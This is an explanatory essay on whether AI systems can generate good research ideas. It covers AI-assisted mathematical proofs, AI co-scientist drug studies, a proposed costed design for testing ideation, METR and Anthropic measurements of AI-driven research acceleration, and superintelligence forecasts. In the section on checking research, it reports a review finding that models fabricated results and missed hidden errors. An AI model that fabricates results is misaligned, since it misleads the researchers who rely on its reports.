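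Human researchers had been making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how Dor Minzer of MIT and two colleagues hurried to publish a milestone result after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof. They posted a 95-page paper three days later. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they had proved a related statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, but OpenAI's results were stronger.

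### A shared idea for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a very precise estimate of how many primes lie below any given number. A person did much more of the ideation here. In his account of the proof, Alpöge says he had planned since his student days to work on the problem. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the work towards a similar situation for the real problem.

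One of his models was Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a simpler setting where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses functions that equal zero at certain points with high multiplicity, as x³ does at 0. Multiplicity can be detected by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The idea, by analogy with function fields, was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed that for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should have about √X links. Alpöge expected that proposal alone to astonish other mathematicians.

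In his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits to little mastery of some of the mathematics. So the direction came from him, and at least one crucial idea came from the model. The proof is decent evidence of what a specialist and an AI can do together, but it doesn't show what either could have done alone.

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, at 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks:

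1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, some by outside contributors, had accepted the proof.

The third check is easy to overlook. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid even if the proof is of a different statement from the one people wanted to prove.

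### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Checking an idea in biology takes weeks and gives noisier answers. Google's co-scientist, which proposed the hypothesis about phage tails, has also suggested new uses for existing drugs. In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) applied it to acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Human experts helped choose which suggestions to test. Three of five repurposed drugs made leukaemia cells less viable in the laboratory. A more novel suggestion, KIRA6, halved the viability of one type of leukaemia cell at 13 nanomolar. These results support the hypotheses but don't establish a treatment, because many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

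*AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan et al., 2025) compared three kinds of drug that the co-scientist suggested for liver scarring with two others chosen by Gary Peltz, who led the study. In small liver-like tissues grown from human cells, two of the AI's three suggestions reduced scarring and neither of Peltz's did. But if two of the five work, both will be among the AI's three 30% of the time by chance. One outside scientist also objected that the AI's drugs were already known to act against scarring. If so, the ideas were good but not very new.

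Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, went through more of the cycle. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robin* how they applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness:

1. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells in the retina to clear away debris.
2. It suggested drugs that might do this, and people tested them on cultured cells.
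3. It analysed the results and proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to a possible mechanism.
4. It suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, an existing eye drug that performed well in the cells.

People chose the disease and did all the physical work, but Robin produced the hypotheses and analysed the data. Its later suggestions could draw on experimental results, unlike a proposal written in advance. Ripasudil was tested only in cells, so whether it helps patients is unknown.

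### One success and a success rate

One original idea from an AI is enough to refute the claim that AI can't have any. The unit distance construction qualifies if a new combination counts as original, but the Unique Games code is the better example if originality requires a new component. The Unique Games Conjecture had been open for 24 years, so the model's training data is unlikely to have contained the whole answer.

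One success doesn't show how often a system succeeds. A company could make the same announcement whether its model solves half the problems it tries or one in a thousand. After OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

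The October release, which included the Unique Games proof, gives a rough success rate. The model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Aaronson counts 372 results, which would be a success rate of about 9%. Huxiu counts 722 manuscripts, which would be 18%, and reports that OpenAI withdrew three and corrected 14 the next day because of sign errors. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) notes that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. These figures are remarkable for open research problems, but OpenAI chose the problems, and a different list could give a very different rate.

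Attempts at a set of problems fixed in advance by other people are more informative about reliability than successes chosen afterwards, even when the set is small. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge written by leading mathematicians. The problems required complete arguments in specialised areas (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). At least five attempts were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, but experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about. Five out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 24% to 76%, and the models have improved since then.

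A low success rate matters much less when a computer can reject the failures. Suppose that 9% of a system's ideas are good, and that a reviewer accepts 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones:

share of accepted ideas that are good = (0.09 × 0.95) / (0.09 × 0.95 + 0.91 × 0.10) ≈ 48%

Suppose a reviewer accepts every good idea and 10% of bad ones. If 10% of the ideas are good, about half of the accepted ideas will be bad. If only 1% are good, about 91% of the accepted ideas will be bad. Reviewers of research proposals are much less reliable than this. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean accepts essentially no invalid proofs, so a mathematician can run thousands of attempts and keep only those that work. An AI system with the same success rate could therefore be very useful in mathematics but a burden in a field where people have to judge each idea.

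In most of these cases, somebody also supplied the problem. The unit distance result came out of a routine evaluation of the model, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, and Alpöge praises people at OpenAI for their good taste in choosing problems. The evidence is therefore about the second half of ideation, proposing a way to attack a problem. Attacking a problem includes some smaller-scale problem finding, since a long proof requires deciding which intermediate statements are worth proving.

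One result from August 2026 is a partial exception. Anthropic asked a version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model failed but raised a known lower bound in a related question about the Riemann zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic describes this result as an unintended by-product of the request. The model had moved from the question it was given to one it could answer, as researchers often do, but the request had already pointed it to the right area.

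### Is a solved problem the same as understanding?

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. Their main argument is roughly this:

1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding.
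2. Famous problems were useful landmarks because solving one usually required new insight, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified.
3. AI companies can now produce solutions faster than anyone can explain or absorb them.
4. So a growing number of solved problems no longer shows that understanding is growing, and pursuing that number could harm mathematics.

The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal. The Riemann proof illustrates the third premise. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but doesn't fully prove any of them. The Lean code settles whether the hypothesis is true, but people are still working out why.

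Gowers (2026) disputes the first premise in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. He argues that mathematicians lie on a spectrum between solving problems in order to understand and seeking understanding in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell those nearer the second end that their attitude is wrong.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that understanding is what matters but argues that its meaning changes. Mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, and some human proofs are too long for one person to absorb. In the same article, M. Levent Doğan adds that universities have long rewarded producing papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at it.

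Another reply is that a new method is itself a form of understanding, whoever or whatever found it. The unit distance result supports this, because people were able to build on the AI's idea and use it on a new problem. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* describes another counterexample that people constructed mostly by themselves, directly inspired by the model's work.

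That reply is less convincing for the Jacobian counterexample, whose coefficients nobody in that study could explain. A method adds to human understanding once people can apply it elsewhere or explain why it works, which may take years for the longer proofs. The medallists are right that people can get a correct answer without understanding it, but the unit distance case shows that AI solutions can also lead to understanding quickly.

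### From checkable problems to open-ended ones

These successes all came in work where people could tell fairly clearly whether an idea had worked. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

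Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

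Part of the argument for a wide gap is that a proof checker can score millions of attempts automatically, so a model can learn from its failures during training. Nobody has a comparable checker for whether a research question is worth asking. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on TasteVal, which scores each experiment, than on Kirgis and colleagues' open questions, which fits this explanation.

Confident descriptions of AI's limits in mathematics have gone out of date very quickly, which supports Patel's view. In August 2026, Schneier sorted AI's advances into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, but by October Moshkovitz was describing a new code. Some of the skills models learn from checkable problems, such as following a long argument or connecting distant fields, should also be useful elsewhere.

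Success in mathematics probably transfers more easily to AI development than to most fields, because much of AI development can be checked. A laboratory can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, even if it can't calculate whether the project was the best use of a year. Patel's prediction for 2030 could therefore be right about much of AI research and wrong about every other field. The mathematical results support a prediction about AI research better than one about all fields, because fields such as history and drug development have no equivalent of Lean, and a single reliable answer in drug development can take years.

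## What a test would have to measure, and what a pass would show

Most of AI's discoveries in mathematics and medicine happened outside planned tests, so it is hard to tell how often the systems succeed or how much of the thinking people did. Planned tests can control for both, but the ones so far have had other faults. A better test would need more construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

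A test can lack construct validity because it leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. TasteVal, for example, supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a system can come up with one. A test can also lack construct validity because its scores depend on something other than that ability, such as the length of a proposal or the skill of whoever writes the code.

Testers can look for these faults by checking whether scores behave as they should. METR, for example, measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Difficulty rose steadily for tasks longer than that, so it increased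 much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

The obvious way to check an ideation test is to see whether ideas with better scores lead to better research. Reviews of proposals did badly on this check in the Stanford team's 2025 execution study, where the scores ideas received before execution were almost unrelated to the scores they received afterward.

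### Eight requirements

The system should choose the problem. People chose the data for BACON and posed most of the famous questions that AI settled in 2026. A tester could instead name a field and a budget and leave the rest to the system, but the results would then have no common scale. If one project reduces falsehoods and another speeds up training, experts have to judge which achievement is worth more, and they often disagree.

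The model should not have access to the test's answers. If the answer key is made from published papers, the model must have finished training before those papers appeared and must be unable to look them up. In *HindSight*, the main example of a successful prediction matched a method that the model may already have read about. A test with no answer key avoids this problem, but the system can still copy an idea from an older paper.

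For that reason, someone should try hard to show that each idea is not new. Gupta and Pruthi's experts confirmed plagiarism in 24% of AI-written documents that had passed the systems' own checks. Their study did not include human ideas for comparison, so a new test should have the same people search for the sources of human and AI ideas without knowing which is which. Paying them for each source they find would encourage a thorough search but also tempt them to exaggerate resemblances, so someone else should decide what counts as a copy.

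The same competent executor should carry out all the ideas. In one experiment, changing the executor halved the share of a model's ideas that produced a valid result. The executor also has to be able to complete whole projects, which is harder than completing their parts. Zhang and colleagues describe SciCode, a test in which experts broke scientific programming problems into smaller steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the steps but only 4.6% of the complete problems. Newer models do far better, but testers should still test their executor on projects with known results.

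Both sides should have equal resources for generating and selecting ideas, because extra attempts can change a result a lot. In another test that Zhang and colleagues cover, OpenAI's o1-preview reached medal standard in 16.9% of its attempts at data-science competitions. With eight attempts at each competition, it reached that standard at least once in 34.1% of the competitions. People benefit from extra attempts too. One study's figure for what experts achieve in 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts.

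The meaning of "equal" is less obvious. In TasteVal, people and models had the same computing time, but Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of a run at $282 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert. For the cost of one expert run, the model could have made about 32. A laboratory would want results at equal cost, while someone comparing abilities might prefer an equal number of attempts, so a good test should report both.

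Each system should produce many ideas, and testers should score the ideas' variety and the quality of the best ones, as well as the average quality. The Stanford agent's 4,000 ideas on a topic contained only about 200 distinct ones, and reviewing a single proposal would not reveal that repetition. The highest-scoring idea may just have had generous reviewers, so the leading ideas need a second set of reviews.

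The test should compare AI with both the median human and the best human. The 2024 study compared AI with roughly typical ideas, whereas TasteVal used the best of about three attempts per task. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of three people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 is about 2.0 above it. "Better than the best expert" therefore means little unless we know how many experts were tested.

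Finally, testers should record every human choice, including who picked the field, who wrote the instructions, who restarted a failed run and who selected the output. In the 2024 study, the AI ideas that Si chose by hand scored higher than the ones the agent chose. Without a record of who chose them, readers would credit the agent with the higher score.

The table rates six tests against the first seven requirements. It leaves out the record of human choices because these tests fix many of those choices in advance. Some of the ratings are debatable.

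| | 2024 Stanford comparison | 2025 execution study | TasteVal | IdeaTaste | *rTaste* | Ideation Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | AI ideas rated more novel | AI ideas lost their lead | Best model beat best experts | AI reached 18% of human level on ideas | Agents' top picks no better than random ones | GPT-5.1 rated highest |
| System chooses the problem | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
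| Uncontaminated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Hostile search for prior art | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Fixed, competent executor | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Equal budgets | No | No | Partly | No | No human side | No human side |
| Best idea and variety | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Human baseline | Roughly median | Roughly median | Best | Published papers | None | None |

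No test meets all the requirements. The tests that give systems more freedom to choose a problem mostly stop at the proposal, and TasteVal, which has the best-controlled execution, gives them no choice of problem. *rTaste* comes closest to combining freedom of choice with controlled execution, but only AI models judged its results.

### One feasible design

A test that met all eight requirements would be expensive but possible, at least in a field where experiments are cheap. For research on training small language models, it could work like this:

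1. The organisers publish the rules and the pass mark in advance, and log every later decision that a person makes.
2. Thirty researchers and 30 separate sessions of one AI system receive the same brief. Each proposes and ranks five projects worth doing, which gives 150 ideas per side. Each project must need no more than 40 hours on one chip.
3. The same coding agent carries out all 300 ideas and sends back any description that is too vague. The researcher or AI session behind each idea reads the results and revises the project once, and the agent runs it again.
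4. Engineers check that the code does what the proposal describes.
5. Specialists search for prior art, and other people sort the ideas into groups to measure variety. Neither group knows who wrote what.
6. Four experts review each finished project blind.
7. The agent repeats the ten highest-scoring projects from each side, and new experts review them.

The revision in step 3 matters because both people and models have better ideas after seeing results. The estimates below use Jaffe and Sherburn's figures of $119 an hour for experts and $282 per run.

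| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | 30 people × 30 hours | $107,000 |
| AI sessions | Same spending limit as the researchers | $107,000 |
| Execution | 300 ideas × 2 runs | $169,000 |
| Checking the code | 300 ideas × 2 hours | $71,000 |
| Searching for prior art | 300 ideas × 3 hours | $107,000 |
| Reviews | 300 projects × 4 hours | $143,000 |
| Repeating the top projects | 20 runs and 80 hours of reviews | $15,000 |
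| Total | | About $720,000 |

This leaves out the organisers' own time and the sorting for variety. Experts could also cost much more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. At that rate of over $300 an hour, the roughly 3,700 hours of human work in this design would cost about $1.15 million.

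The 150 ideas on each side would not be fully independent, because ideas from one person or session tend to resemble one another. If the scores of two ideas from the same source have a correlation of 0.2, then:

effective number of ideas = 150 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 83

margin of error = 1.96 × √(2/83) ≈ 0.30 standard deviations

By the same calculation, the 43 projects in the 2025 study give a margin of about 0.60. The organisers could set a stricter pass mark, such as requiring the results to rule out an AI average half a standard deviation or more below the human average. An AI exactly as good as the researchers would meet this condition about 90% of the time, and one that really was half a standard deviation worse would meet it about 2.5% of the time. They could also require that the AI's ten best projects hold up in the second round of reviews, and that its ideas are copies no more often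 than the human ones.

The design still has weaknesses. Researchers might hold back their best ideas, although letting them keep the rights and publish first would help. A limit of 40 hours on one chip rules out ideas that work only at a large scale. The reviewers would have to judge importance soon after the work was finished, so a second review a few years later would be useful. A pass would be evidence only about small-scale machine learning, and a similar test in biology would cost far more and take much longer.

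### Research without good ideas

Even a very good test of ideation would be a poor test of whether an AI can do research autonomously if such research didn't require good ideas. The first of the argument's four premises was that an autonomous researcher must produce its own ideas. One objection is that a machine might get results by trying a huge number of mediocre ideas.

TasteVal seems to support this objection. The best model beat the best experts, yet none of the models' labelled submissions was classed as Invented. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the progress to "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. Zhang and colleagues report a similar result on MLRC-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research competitions, where ratings of how innovative the agents' methods were were almost uncorrelated with how well the methods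 worked (−0.06).

But these results are stronger evidence against the need for inventions than against the need for ideas. Most of the successful submissions in TasteVal combined published components in a new way. That is a research idea in the ordinary sense, and most of the experts did the same. Both tests also supplied a goal and a score, and a program can't search by trial and error until someone has decided what counts as an improvement.

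How far trial and error can replace good ideas depends on how much each trial costs. If one idea in 1,000 works, a success costs as much as 1,000 trials on average, compared with 20 trials if one idea in 20 works.

| Cost of one trial | One idea in 1,000 works | One idea in 20 works |
|---|---|---|
| $282 (a run like those in TasteVal) | $282,000 | $5,640 |
| $50,000 (a hypothetical laboratory study) | $50 million | $1 million |

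A rich company might pay $282,000 for an important improvement to its models, but few laboratories could spend $50 million on each success. Good ideas are therefore closer to being necessary when experiments are slow, expensive or hard to interpret. A system that fails the test might still do useful research on its own in small-scale machine learning, where ideation is easiest to test.

### What else a researcher has to do

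Passing wouldn't be sufficient either, because a researcher also has to carry out the work, notice mistakes and keep going when the first attempts fail. Suppose a project needs a good idea, sound execution, honest checking and persistence, and a system has an independent 80% chance of managing each. It would complete 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of its projects, and even if its ideas were always good, it would complete only about 51%.

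AI systems seem particularly weak at checking research. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed work up to June 2026 and concluded that leading models still fabricated results and missed hidden errors. They also describe code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm, which an agent can easily miss if it only checks whether the code runs. Models have improved since then, but most of the papers in *Into the Unknown* still failed an integrity check, even though the agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

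The same weakness appears in TasteVal, despite the models' high scores. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less protection against mistaking chance variation for a real improvement.

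AI systems have become more persistent. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs found a better solution after the first 30 hours of computing time, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But a system can run for a long time without persisting with a hard question. Kong and colleagues report that *FARS* ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers, one every 2.3 hours on average. A human researcher might spend that long on one disappointing result, and some disappointing results are worth that much time.

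### How much a pass should count

Premise 4 requires only that matching experts is evidence that a system can do autonomous research, so a test can be useful even if passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for that ability. The test's usefulness depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate among systems that could do autonomous research divided by the pass rate among systems that couldn't.

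Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a system could do autonomous research in some field. If 90% of capable systems would pass the test and 50% of other systems would too, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. After a pass, the probability that the system is capable is:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 44%

If only 5% of other systems would pass, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to about 89%. The table also shows the effect of a fail, and a case where some capable systems do badly on ideation because they work by trial and error.

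| Capable systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 90% | 5% | 89% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how the objections to premises 1 and 4 affect the argument. If research is possible without good ideas, fewer capable systems pass, which mostly weakens the evidence from a fail. If systems can pass without being able to do research, a pass is weaker evidence. In the first row, the test is much better at ruling a system out than at showing that it is capable.

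The eight requirements are mostly meant to lower the pass rate of incapable systems. A hostile search catches copied ideas, execution catches ideas that only sound good, and the record of human choices catches systems that relied on a person's selection. None of the requirements tests whether a system would check its own results if nobody else did, so a 5% pass rate for incapable systems may be too optimistic even for a carefully designed test of ideation.

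A test that relies only on blind review of proposals probably belongs nearer the first row. The 2024 agent roughly matched typical experts on proposals, but its ideas did badly once people carried them out, and the same team's agent for executing ideas was unreliable. It therefore looks like the system could pass without being close to autonomous research. One example can't establish how often such systems would pass, but it makes a very low rate hard to believe.

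Several passes also add less evidence than they seem to. Two independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would raise the probability from 30% to 58%. But if both systems learned to write appealing proposals from similar data, the second pass may reflect the same flaw in the test and add almost no evidence.

### Watching AI do research

People have less need of an indirect test if they can observe AI doing research, and AI companies have the best opportunity to do so. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

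Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. It is one step below full autonomy, which none of the work reached.

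The increase since February is large enough that something has probably changed, even if Claude is a generous rater. It is weaker evidence about ideation, because a high-level instruction can contain the whole idea. For example, if a researcher tells an agent to test whether a certain change to training reduces errors, Claude could lead that work without choosing the problem or the approach.

METR had access to more of the evidence, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on staff interviews and internal data. Its main estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Globaia, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current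 speed-up, mainly by helping human researchers. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without them, though researchers described "signs of life".

This suggests that AI can greatly accelerate research before it can do research autonomously. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, which is a little surprising if AI systems are short of good ideas. One explanation is that people still supply enough good ideas. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

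In a second METR report that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models directly. They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. One of the judgement tasks, designing new evaluations of AI, was close to ideation. METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and how, so this is some of the more direct evidence that ideation lags behind execution, although it covers only one kind of idea, judged by one organisation's staff.

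The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

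AI systems may also have shorter horizons in ordinary work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to real work being much messier. Choosing what to do is part of that messiness, so weak ideation might explain some of the difference, but these figures don't separate its effect from other causes.

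### Safety thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they watch for. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as an important capability to track. The concern is that AI systems could speed up the development of their successors so much that people can't make them safe in time.

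Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" doesn't mention ideation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work.
2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

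In a securities filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

The company could therefore cross its threshold while people still have all the important ideas. This makes sense for a safety policy, because faster progress leaves less time to deal with risks, whoever has the ideas. But crossing the threshold isn't evidence that AI has passed a test of ideation, and passing one wouldn't count towards the threshold unless the ideas sped up progress.

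A test of ideation could still provide an earlier warning. If people's ideas are one of the last limits on the pace of research, a system that could replace those ideas might speed up research suddenly. A measure of overall speed would show the speedup only after it had started.

### Forecasts built on taste

Forecasters care about research taste because extra researchers can't help much if they lack the computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model from Cotra, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so a company would need nine times (3²) as much labour to make discoveries three times as fast with the same computing power. Better taste can also make up for limited computing power, because needing half as many experiments helps a researcher as much as having twice the computing power.

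Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts how AI will develop. They started from the values that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, had chosen in August 2026. These assumed that research taste doubles with every 8 points or so on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier had doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. The change had a large effect:

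| | Kokotajlo's values | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that better taste alone makes research keep accelerating | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the recent trend continues, that it applies to research run on far more than one chip, and that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly. The last assumption is especially doubtful because models did poorly when they had to design useful evaluations for METR or pursue open questions for Kirgis and colleagues. If problem choice improves more slowly than experimental taste, the acceleration would be weaker. Progress could also slow if it starts to require new ideas instead of better tuning.

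Other biases lead TasteVal to understate the models' potential. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to get the best performance from the models, which cost far less than the experts. AI companies may not have started training models specifically for experimental taste. Large laboratories also run many experiments in parallel, and models may be improving faster at using parallel experiments than TasteVal can measure.

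A second calculation shows how much depends on full automation. Tom Cunningham and colleagues developed an economic model of when AI research could keep speeding itself up. Each extra point on the Epoch index has to raise research effort by about 15.4%, and they estimated the actual effect at about 9%. TasteVal's trend adds another channel, since doubling every 4.6 points amounts to:

ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151 per point

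This counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. Jaffe and Sherburn find that if AI directs all the experiments and no research spending goes to people, progress sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers, which is also uncertain. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A company that still needs people to choose its problems may therefore be in a very different position from one that doesn't.

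Kokotajlo's August values are already out of date. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic, not because of a new measurement of how well AI chooses problems.
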